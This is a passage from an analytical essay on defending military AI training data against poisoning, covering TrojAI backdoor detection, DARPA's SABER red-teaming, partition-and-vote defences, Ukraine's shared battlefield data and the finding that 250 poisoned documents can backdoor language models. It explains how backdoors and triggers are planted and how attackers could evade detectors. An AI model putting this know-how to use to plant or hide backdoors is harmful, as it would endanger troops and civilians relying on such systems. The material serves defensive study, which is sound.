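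*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' by 10 September. Michael expected to finish the move that month and said that Maven had switched months before. The designation, which rested on two laws, was still in dispute. A federal court in California had ruled on one, and Michael was waiting for an appeals court in Washington to rule on the other.

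The episode shows that a government can replace a major supplier within months, at least when it has money and several rivals to choose from. The dispute in this account was over how the military could use the models, and nobody in it alleges that Anthropic's data were corrupt, so the episode does not test data security. A government can also use a power to exclude suppliers for security reasons to pressure a company in a contract dispute. If companies come to see the power that way, they may be slower to volunteer information about their own security problems, which would weaken the reporting that the Senate bill relies on.

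Michael concluded instead that the Pentagon's mistake was to depend on a single model. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy AI on classified networks. Having several suppliers protects an army against losing one of them, but it also leaves the army with several sets of training data it cannot inspect. An enemy needs to corrupt only the set behind the model that a particular officer uses.

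### Scarce data and restricted tools

Another objection is that national control worsens the existing shortage of good military data. Each requirement for a clearance or an approved building, and each banned source, reduces the number of people who can collect, label or learn from the data. A start-up with a better way of detecting trucks under camouflage netting, for example, may never get access to real footage.

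Restrictions can also make tools worse to use. One US official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home with a commercial model what took him four hours on government systems. He blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the software to his inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it points to a security problem, because people with slow official tools are tempted to use unofficial ones. Section 1512 calls for an assessment of unauthorised AI software.

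Supporters of control can reply that a state can pay once to collect and check a large dataset, then give many vetted companies access to it. This helps small firms, which could not gather so much battlefield footage alone. Ukraine's platform works this way. The argument is convincing for a state with enough footage and staff, but much less so for one with a few hundred pictures and no spare annotators.

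It also depends on money. The Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It put the request in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large reconciliation bill for defence was probably no longer viable, and said the administration was considering "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Until the administration secures the money, much of the secret training would have to happen in company-owned data centres accredited by the government.

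### Insiders and the single target

Moving data from a company to a ministry replaces one group of insiders with another. A cleared annotator can still relabel an ambulance, and his clearance may give him access to more frames than a freelancer would see. Government custody is not automatically better, as the Pentagon's auditors found weaknesses at the military services as well as at contractors in 2020. National control therefore still requires access controls and signed logs at each stage of the chain.

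A central store is also a more valuable target. Suppose that ten companies each keep their own drone footage, and that each store has an independent 5% chance of being corrupted by an intruder in a given year. The chance that at least one store is corrupted is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but the chance that all ten are corrupted in the same year is practically zero. Now suppose the government moves everything into one store and guards it well enough to cut the annual risk to 1%. The expected number of corrupted datasets falls from 0.5 a year to 0.1, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all ten companies train their detectors on the same corrupted data.

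Whether a central store is better depends on whether the army fears frequent small failures more than a rare general one. A central store is clearly better for software that predicts truck breakdowns. But a general failure of target recognition in a major war could be disastrous, and an enemy would spend far more to cause one than to corrupt a single company's files.

The comparison slightly understates the case for the central store, because ten companies are seldom independent of one another. If they all hire the same labelling firm or start from the same foundation model, they share a point of failure, perhaps without knowing it. A government that maps its suppliers can at least find these shared dependencies.

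A government can also deliberately keep some of its data and detectors separate from the rest. It can store a signed copy of the dataset offline under different administrators, and pay one or two companies to train detectors on footage they collected separately. If the main detectors miss a truck with a chequered square on its roof and the others find it, analysts will have reason to look for tampering.

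## The case for assuming that some data are corrupted

A government that pays for a spare dataset and a second detector accepts that its main controls may fail. The third approach to protecting military data makes the same assumption about every dataset and model. On this view, no army can stop a capable state from corrupting some of its data, so it has to build models and plan operations that still work when some of the data are false.

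The attacker has the advantage because he can target a single annotator, supplier or captured drone and keep trying for years, while the defender has to protect all of them. Even if an army kept 99.99% of a 5-million-frame dataset free of false data, 500 false frames would remain, and nobody would know which ones. Other attacks, such as parking a wooden decoy truck on a real road, bypass the controls entirely. Defenders who follow zero trust already assume that an enemy is inside their network. Under the third approach, they also assume that he has corrupted some of their data.

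Preparing for bad data also helps against honest mistakes and drift, because a commander can act on a discrepancy between two sources without first proving sabotage.

### Inspecting the finished model

An army can examine a finished truck detector even without the training data. In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started TrojAI, a programme that tested how well inspectors can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

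Reese and colleagues describe it as a contest in rounds. The organisers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round, research teams practised on models labelled as clean or backdoored, then wrote software to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor. NIST ran the software on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet, so that no team could examine those models by hand. The rounds began with image classifiers and later included object detectors, malware filters and language models.

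The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running it on any pictures. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. To inspect a truck detector, the software might add a random patch to many pictures of trucks and keep adjusting the patch until the detector misses them. If one small patch works on nearly every picture, the model may well have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

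The main score is how often the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.96 means 96% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the best reported scores for trigger inversion in six rounds.

| Round | Type of model | Hidden test models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 |
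| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifiers | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 |

The results for object detectors, which matter most for drone footage, are good. The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only 12 models. Results also varied widely between teams. In February 2021, the best team scored 0.93 and another scored 0.61.

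### Where inspection failed

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A search for a trigger can turn up a pattern, like the one Woo and Lee printed for car roofs, that fools a clean model. The problem would probably be worse outside the contest, where far fewer than half of all models have backdoors. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, and detection software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the clean models. It will flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only one warning in 12 will be right.

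Software that did well in one round often did badly in another. Programs written for the image classifiers of December 2020 generally performed poorly on those of February 2021. Some teams' later programs worked better across rounds, but adapting them from images to language still took a lot of extra work.

Unreliable backdoors were sometimes harder to find. The April 2024 round included only backdoored language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers. In the worst case, a detector did about as well as guessing. But in a similar experiment on question-answering models, the typical score fell by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger can still be worth planting if it will appear often in the model's inputs, for instance on the roofs of a hundred trucks.

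Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Some backdoors in language models are triggered by an idea or by the course of a conversation, and no program can search through every possible idea and conversation. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and warn that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are becoming too large for the defences. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion.

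Some repairs worked well in tests, but none could guarantee that a backdoor was gone. One program compared an image classifier's internal response to each new picture with its responses to 300 clean pictures, and corrected the new response where necessary. The triggers then worked only 7% of the time, while the backdoored models still classified 96% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Inspecting a small truck detector is therefore worthwhile, particularly if the army can train similar models for comparison. A clean result should reduce suspicion of corruption but not eliminate it.

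### Testing battlefield AI under attack

A red team plays the enemy and can attack a whole system in the field instead of examining a model on a computer. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that a model's success in normal conditions is no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is present. The white paper recommends software that searches simulations for failures before a system enters service, though it lists jamming and spoofing among the next steps.

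There is little public evidence from the field. In late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles in South Australia. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called the red-teaming rigorous, but it gives no results.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to fill this gap with a two-year programme called SABER. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, and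 then the same with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told the magazine that testers had focused too much on the model and should also attack the sensors, the data links and the surroundings.

The exercises should be harder for the attackers than most laboratory tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists ordinary cameras and laser rangefinders on the ground vehicles, and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drones. The red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows about each system, which should show how much stolen information about a system would help an attacker.

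BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract only this year, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not appear to have published results yet, and its *SABER* page still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

Poisoning is harder to rehearse than jamming. *AI Integrity* (2026) urges the US government to run red-team exercises at leading AI companies, but is uncertain how to test attacks on the data used in a model's original training. One obstacle is presumably cost, since a realistic test could require retraining a large model. A truck detector is small enough to make retraining practical. A red team could plant false frames in a copy of the dataset, train a detector on it and see whether the army's staff notice.

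*AI Integrity* also recommends giving the attackers every advantage in the early rounds, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and then removing these advantages one at a time. The point at which the defenders begin to stop the attacks shows how much protection they need.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Another defence limits the harm from bad data without having to find them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed splitting a training set into separate portions, training one model on each and combining the models' predictions by vote.

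Suppose an army divides its training pictures among 250 models. Software assigns each picture to a model using a number calculated only from that picture and its label, so an attacker who adds a picture cannot move any of the others. Each model trains separately. When a new picture arrives, all 250 models classify it, and the system uses the most common answer.

For one frame, 160 models vote "truck", 60 vote "tank" and 30 vote "car". Each added poisoned item can affect only one model. At worst, it changes a vote for "truck" into a vote for "tank", which cuts the 100-vote lead of "truck" over "tank" by two.

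| Poisoned items added | Truck | Tank | Car | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 60 | 30 | Truck |
| 49 | 111 | 109 | 30 | Truck |
| 50 | 110 | 110 | 30 | Tie |
| 51 | 109 | 111 | 30 | Tank |

Adding 49 items cannot change the answer, whatever they contain and whichever models the attacker sends them to. With 50, the answer depends on the tie-breaking rule.

Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different model, so that one model loses a picture and another gains one. The guarantee for this frame therefore covers only 24 altered pictures. The guarantee also varies from frame to frame. If the vote were 130 for "truck", 115 for "tank" and five for "car", the answer would be safe against only seven added pictures.

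The guarantee means that the poisoned data cannot change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, all 250 models may mistake a wooden truck for a real one. The guarantee also does not cover evasion, because a printed pattern can fool many of the trained models at once.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a small share of the data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of object. They also tested a second version of the method, for attackers who can change labels but not pictures.

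| Models | Accuracy, any data may be false | Added or deleted items withstood | Accuracy, only labels may be false | Changed labels withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | No figure | 89.0% | 392 |

The numbers withstood are those at which half of the test pictures were still guaranteed to get the right answer. With 1,000 models, the first version fell short of half even without an attack.

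Under the first version, adding models weakened the guarantee, even though it raised the guarantee's upper limit, which is half the number of models. Each of the 250 models learned from only about 200 pictures and was right 35% of the time, so their votes were spread over more answers and the winning answer's lead shrank.

The second version did much better because all the models shared what software had learned from the full set of unlabelled pictures, and only the labels were divided among them. This would suit an army whose drones sign their frames but whose labels pass through several companies. But a false picture could affect every model, so the pictures would have to be trustworthy.

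The computing load rises mainly when the system is in use. By Levine and Feizi's reported training times, 250 models took about 145 minutes of work on one graphics processor, compared with 75 minutes for 50 models. That is manageable, and the models can train in parallel. But every new frame must pass through all 250 models, which is demanding for a drone's own chip. A ground station could do this more easily, if it receives the video.

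Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) later improved the method in *Run-Off Election* by adding a second vote between the two leading answers. This raised the share of pictures with a guaranteed correct answer by up to three or four percentage points. They too tested it on small pictures of handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. A truck detector also has to find each vehicle, so the boxes its 250 models draw around vehicles would have to be matched before their votes could be counted.

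Large foundation models are harder to protect by voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) relates the amount of poison a voting system can withstand to the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples one model needs. If a truck detector needs 20,000 frames, 5 million frames are enough to train 250 detectors. A company that puts most of the text it can collect into one foundation model has too little left to train a second. Foundation models also write free text, and 250 summaries of the same report will seldom match closely enough to count as votes.

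An army cannot avoid this by adapting one foundation model into 250 detectors. If the original model has a backdoor, all 250 may inherit it and vote for the same wrong answer. The guarantee would cover only the frames that the army added afterwards.

Voting also does not remove the need to keep data clean. With 250 models, the guarantee can never cover more than 125 added items, and the dataset that was 99.99% clean still had 500 false frames. The vote may still be correct beyond that limit, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

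### Independent sources for grave decisions

Commanders can also limit the effect of false data through how they make decisions. Before a strike near a hospital, for example, an army could require two sources that an enemy would have to deceive separately. Drone video and a satellite picture do not meet this test if the same wooden decoy truck can fool both, and neither do two detectors trained on the same frames. Pairing an image with an intercepted radio call about the truck is better, because an enemy who fakes both has to coordinate two deceptions.

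Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study of AI in command systems, gives an example of this kind of reasoning. Software detects that a group of armoured vehicles is oddly spaced. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a formation protecting something valuable such as air defences. They then search for the radio signals and supply vehicles they would expect under each explanation. The same search could expose dummy vehicles, unless the enemy had also faked the signals and supplies.

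Pfaff argues that a good record is not enough reason to trust a military AI system. An operator can check whether a vehicle is a tank by looking at the sensor data, but nobody can check a prediction of the enemy's intentions that way. Outcomes can also mislead, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have relied on a chance correlation. His argument is about trust in general, but it applies more strongly to a backdoored model, which performs well until its input contains the trigger.

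Relying on experience is also risky because people may accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. An enemy who knows what a commander expects can supply false data to match. Pfaff therefore wants command systems to show uncertainty, preserve human judgment and learn from feedback. He would assess the people and machines together, by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, help staff form plausible explanations and improve decisions over time.

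### Deception exercises, fallbacks and limits on use

An army can test how its staff cope with false data by planting some in an exercise. Without telling the operators, the organisers might park dummy trucks, spoof a drone's position and slip a false report into the system. They would then record which falsehoods the staff accepted, how long they took to detect the others and whether the warning reached neighbouring units. Afterwards, the organisers must remove the planted material from the archive so that it does not corrupt the next training set.

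A fallback without AI needs people as well as maps and radios. Pfaff cites a 2024 report that the fire support staff of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, who coordinate artillery and air strikes, used AI to do with 20 people work that took many more during the Iraq War. If the software fails, those 20 cannot do all the old work by hand. Returning to an earlier version of the model will not help if that version is also corrupt. A realistic plan would have the staff handle fewer targets more slowly, and would specify in advance which tasks to drop.

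When nobody can vouch for the data, the army can restrict how it uses the software's output. A drone crew could use a detector trained on unverified pictures from the web to decide where to look again, but not to add a target to a strike list. The same data might be acceptable for predicting truck breakdowns, where a wrong answer usually leads to an unnecessary inspection. These limits need to be built into the software itself, because a tentative finding can look like an established fact once somebody copies it into a report.

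### What tests and human checks miss

Critics of this approach can reply that tests detect only the kinds of manipulation they were designed to detect. A red team that practised with nets and branches, for example, might not have thought of painting trucks with zebra stripes. TrojAI's teams knew that about half the models had backdoors, and they could practise on examples. A hostile state would look for a kind of trigger the inspectors had not considered. It could also use TrojAI's public datasets to build its own detector, and keep only the backdoors the detector missed.

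Voting is the exception, because its guarantee does not depend on anyone foreseeing the attack. It also loses the most accuracy and covers the fewest systems. For the other measures, an army can reduce the problem by employing several red teams that do not share their methods. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team, which offers some support for this approach.

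Human checks have a different weakness, which is a lack of time. At a 2026 exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier (*AI warfare is here*, 2026). A person approved the target before the artillery fired, and nothing in the account suggests that this check failed. But three minutes leaves little time to send another drone or question the source of a report, and an officer who has seen the software give the right answer a hundred times may not want to do either. He may also be relying on the same false data as the software, in which case his approval adds no protection.

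Too much suspicion also does harm. As Conti noted, doubt alone can push an army back to slower methods, and an enemy could create that doubt with only a rumour of poisoning. The slowest checks are therefore better reserved for irreversible decisions. Exercises can show what those checks require. If staff need ten minutes to expose most planted targets, a three-minute procedure cannot include the check, and the commander has to choose between waiting and accepting the risk.

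## The case for speed and wide sharing

A commander who waits for another check also takes a risk, because the truck may be gone before the second drone arrives. Supporters of the fourth approach to military data think armies give this risk too little weight. They would share data sooner and more widely, and accept the greater exposure.

Suppose a drone crew films the first truck painted in a new striped pattern. If the video stays in that unit's archive, developers can no more train models on it than if an enemy had deleted it, and crews in the next sector keep missing striped trucks that carry shells to the front.

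Late data do harm throughout a war, whereas no government has publicly confirmed a case of poisoned military training data. A rule that holds every picture for two weeks is therefore sure to do harm, while the poisoning it is meant to prevent may be rare.

### The Pentagon's orders of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, makes the most forceful official case for this view in an AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He counts data from two decades of American operations among the country's main strengths, but adds, "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it."

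His orders on data enforce a 2021 policy that required the whole department to share its data. Each service and agency had 30 days to give the Chief Digital and AI Office an up-to-date catalogue of its data at every classification level, including how to access it. That office can order any of the data released to a cleared user with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". Anyone who refuses one of its requests has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the matter or send it to the deputy secretary.

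A cleared developer building a truck detector might learn from the catalogue that the Marine Corps holds night footage of trucks, and ask the office to obtain it. The Corps could still refuse, but it could no longer leave the request unanswered for months.

These orders are less radical than the surrounding language suggests, because they keep clearances and security rules in place. In other parts of the memo, I worry more about data integrity than about secrecy.

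Hegseth's memo lists testing, certification and security authorisations among the possible "blockers", and gives a monthly Barrier Removal Board the authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute. The board therefore cannot waive sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act. But the NSA's advice on hashes, signatures and audits is non-binding, so a programme in a hurry can skip it without asking the board. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper for programme managers, sets the memo's demands for speed beside the act's binding requirements. Managers have to meet both.

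Hegseth also wants companies' newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. That leaves inspectors little time to look for backdoors.

He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI does not quite do what people intend. He does not estimate either risk. In the unclassified text, he requires measures of deployment speed, operational cycle time, use and effect on missions, but not a count of the false data a system accepted.

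### Ukraine's shared frames

Ukraine adopted a similar policy during wartime. In March 2026 its cabinet passed a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models on battlefield data. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that he wanted to beat Russia "in every technological cycle". He expected partners' work on the data to bring new technology to the front sooner.

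About 30 Ukrainian companies now use Avengers Labs, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos to Train Artificial Intelligence*. Companies pay nothing for the data but must license the resulting software to Ukraine's army. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August to become the first foreign partner (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). It has invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects.

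*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the safeguards. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release so that they do not endanger troops who are still fighting. British companies must run their software inside a secure perimeter, and they can take away trained models but cannot download the dataset. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also rejects applicants whose owners or managers have Russian ties, as well as those that own businesses in Russia, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

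These rules mainly protect secrecy. A developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that training footage could reveal where units operate and how they choose targets.

The perimeter can also help against poisoning if companies can read the frames but not change them. Each new reader then adds a risk of theft but no new way to alter a label. The people and machines that supply new material are a greater danger to integrity, and there are many of them. Euromaidan Press reports more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air.

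Ukraine shares its data unusually widely but deliberately delays releasing it, which complicates the case for speed. A two-day delay would matter much less than a two-month one. The delay also gives staff time to check labels, so Ukraine may be able to improve the data's integrity without making anyone wait longer.

There is less evidence on how much the shared frames improve models. Fakti.bg reports that the head of one company claims false signals stayed below 5% during training. Performance in training is a poor guide to performance on the battlefield, and without a comparison with a model trained on other data, the figure does not show how much sharing helped.

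### How sharing can make data safer

More users may find more errors. Suppose a frame has a false label, and each firm that uses the dataset has an independent 10% chance of noticing it. If 30 firms use the dataset, the chance that at least one notices is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰).

Sharing data with more firms also gives a thief more chances to steal it, by the same arithmetic. If each of the 30 firms has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). An army might accept that risk for old pictures of enemy trucks but not for footage that reveals where its own crews are hiding.

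The benefit also depends on firms looking at individual pictures and reporting the errors they find. A sandbox can restrict firms' access to individual pictures, and Ukraine's announcements don't describe a channel for reporting errors. A ministry could add one cheaply, and should send each reported error to a reviewer instead of letting the firm edit the label.

Wide sharing could also make common tests possible. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) proposes that ministries give battlefield data to all relevant contractors and require them to test their AI on these data before an army adopts it. Such a test could expose a detector that fails on striped trucks, whoever built it. But a false label in a shared test will distort every product's results, and contractors can tune their products to test pictures they have already seen.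 Ministries should therefore keep some test pictures to themselves.

Copies can survive an attack that destroys the original. Kot and colleagues recall that Amazon helped Ukraine move critical government data abroad for this reason. Comparing two archives can also reveal tampering. If their hashes for frame 120 differ, somebody has changed one of the files. This works only if the archives do not automatically overwrite each other, since an update that spreads a false label to every copy also removes the evidence.

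Sharing can also expose a false report in battle. Suppose one unit's drone receives spoofed coordinates and reports a truck in the wrong place, while a neighbouring unit's drone reports the same truck 300 metres from there. Software can flag the conflict if both reports reach the same headquarters. Otherwise, each unit will have a plausible picture and no reason to doubt it.

### The Army's command system

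The US Army hopes to get this kind of sharing from Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads one of the prototypes with partners including the data-analysis company Palantir. Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' U.S. army memo says* (2025). In a live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers used the system for 26 howitzer missions. Anduril says they fired within seconds, while a crew with the old equipment struggled with delays.

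On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. He reported that:

- any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need;
- the system kept no log of what users did;
- it hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed;
- one application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

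Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access. He suspected "a rush to get capabilities into the system", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The press accounts leave unclear whether ordinary users could change data or only read it. If they could change it, someone might have moved a truck on the commander's map, and investigators would have had no log showing who did it. Even with read-only access, a spy with one stolen login could have seen far more than that user's job required.

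Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the risks.

By August 2026, the system brought together more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering service, and that the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and quarantined it while staff investigated. Another security change saved time by letting soldiers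 log in once instead of repeatedly typing long passwords in combat gloves.

Supporters of speed can fairly say that the process worked, because a reviewer found the flaws while the system was still a prototype. But there may be no way to find out whether an intruder copied or changed anything before the Army added logging.

The evidence for the fixes also comes mostly from the Army and its suppliers. Officials told Axios about scans and quarantine, but those measures do not show whether each user can now reach only the data they need. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) criticises the lack of a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate, but does not judge whether the Army has corrected the flaws described in the memo. It cites an Army evaluation of an early 2026 test that deferred a review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

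Meanwhile, the stakes are rising. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to link data and applications across the force. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with it by the end of fiscal year 2032. In *Army leaders*, an August article from the U.S. Army, one leader says the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough".

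### What allied policies cover and omit

Kot and colleagues reviewed published data policies from NATO and eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Spain, Britain and the United States. All of them value battlefield data, mostly as a way to give commanders a better picture. Only three had published policies that gave the state some control over the data.

Germany's control was limited to a future combat aircraft programme, whose contractors must supply operational data through a central platform. Britain required contractors to share data from their tests, including drone tests, but did not specify whether developers could use it to build new AI. Only the United States had a policy for using battlefield data to improve AI, but companies' property rights undermined it. The Pentagon often could not get data from systems it subscribed to or had helped to build.

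Many of the delays described in the study come from contracts, incompatible formats, excessive secrecy and case-by-case reviews before release to allies, and have little to do with checking whether data are true. In some places, staff still have to move classified files by hand because the networks do not connect. An army could remove much of this delay without skipping any hash or label reviews, so sharing data faster does not have to weaken its integrity.

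The review covers published documents, not practice, and it appeared before Hegseth's memo and Ukraine's resolution. The researchers argue that more battlefield data would make AI more robust, but they did not test this with an experiment.

Kot and colleagues describe battlefield data as an "artificial club good" because many developers can use the same frame, but the state can exclude outsiders. They want defence ministries to set the rules of entry, monitor access and punish misuse. They would treat live tactical data more strictly than older data collected for training, and leave each dataset with the team that knows it best instead of moving everything into one store. This would allow wide sharing among members under firm national control, and keeping the stores separate would avoid some of the danger of a single target. A catalogue linking the stores would still be valuable to a spy,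 because it would show where everything is.

### Where the disagreement lies

Hegseth's orders still require clearances, and the NSA and its partners do not want to lock all data away. The two sides differ first over who may see data. Traditional need-to-know rules require the user to justify access, while Hegseth puts more of the burden on the office that refuses it. Zero trust can work with either rule, since software can check every request and still approve most of them.

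Refusing to share data and releasing it also differ in who bears the risk. An official who refuses a request from the central office must explain why within a week, but the memo sets no similar deadline for justifying a release. If the released data later mislead a truck detector, crews and civilians suffer the harm, perhaps years afterwards, and investigators may never trace it to the decision. A signed record of who released the data and which checks they skipped would make officials more equally accountable for both decisions.

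The disagreement over how long checks may take is the easiest to measure. Suppose that each day of delay causes an army to miss two trucks it would otherwise have found. Suppose also that unchecked frames would cause it to miss 40 trucks on average, because some contain sabotage, and that each day of checking removes about 39% of the remaining harm. After t days, the expected number of missed trucks is:

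2t + 40e^(−t/2)

The table compares this case with one in which sabotage is a tenth as harmful, so that 40 becomes 4.

| Days held for checks | Missed trucks, serious threat | Missed trucks, small threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| 14 | 28.0 | 28.0 |

The army does best to wait about four and a half days under the serious threat and to release the frames at once under the small one. A two-week queue is a poor choice in both cases. The numbers are invented, and missed trucks are a narrow measure of harm, since a strike on an ambulance would justify a much longer check.

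An army can use its own archive to estimate how much delay hurts a detector and how much checking helps. To measure the effect of delay, developers can train copies of the detector on footage that ends one day, one week or one month before a test date, then compare how many trucks each copy finds. To measure the effect of checking, a red team can plant false labels and count how many the reviewers catch each day.

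The third number, the harm that real attacks would do, is much harder to estimate because it depends on how often attacks happen. Armies need access logs, records of changes and incident reports to find that out, and even these will miss some attacks. Supporters of speed have their own reason to insist on good logs, because if sabotage is as rare as they believe, logs are the best way to show it. Keeping them also adds almost nothing to a commander's wait.

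## Can manipulated training data be found before a model learns from it?

Holding frames back for checks helps only if the checks can find the manipulated ones. Data screening, or searching a dataset for manipulated items before training a model on it, matters to every approach to protecting military data. If it works, an army can accept frames from many sources, remove the bad ones and guard the rest with signatures and access control, and protecting each stage of the chain may be enough. If it fails, a false frame that arrives with a valid signature will stay in the dataset, and the army has to rely more on choosing its suppliers and on designing models and procedures that tolerate bad data. Screening also matters to supporters of speed, because software that could screen new frames in an hour would remove most of the case for a two-week queue.

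The difficulty of finding poisoned data depends partly on how much of it an attacker needs, and studies in 2025 produced very different figures. In one, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In another, an attack on a military vehicle detector failed more than half the time, even when 30% of the training images were poisoned.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it takes more poisoned samples to compromise a larger model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text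 as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean training text. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was for the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared how unpredictable its continuations were. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text.

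The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Its success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

The researchers found much the same when they adapted finished models with a smaller set of examples, which is closer to what an army does with a commercial model. In these tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues note that the examples used to adapt models often come from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate.

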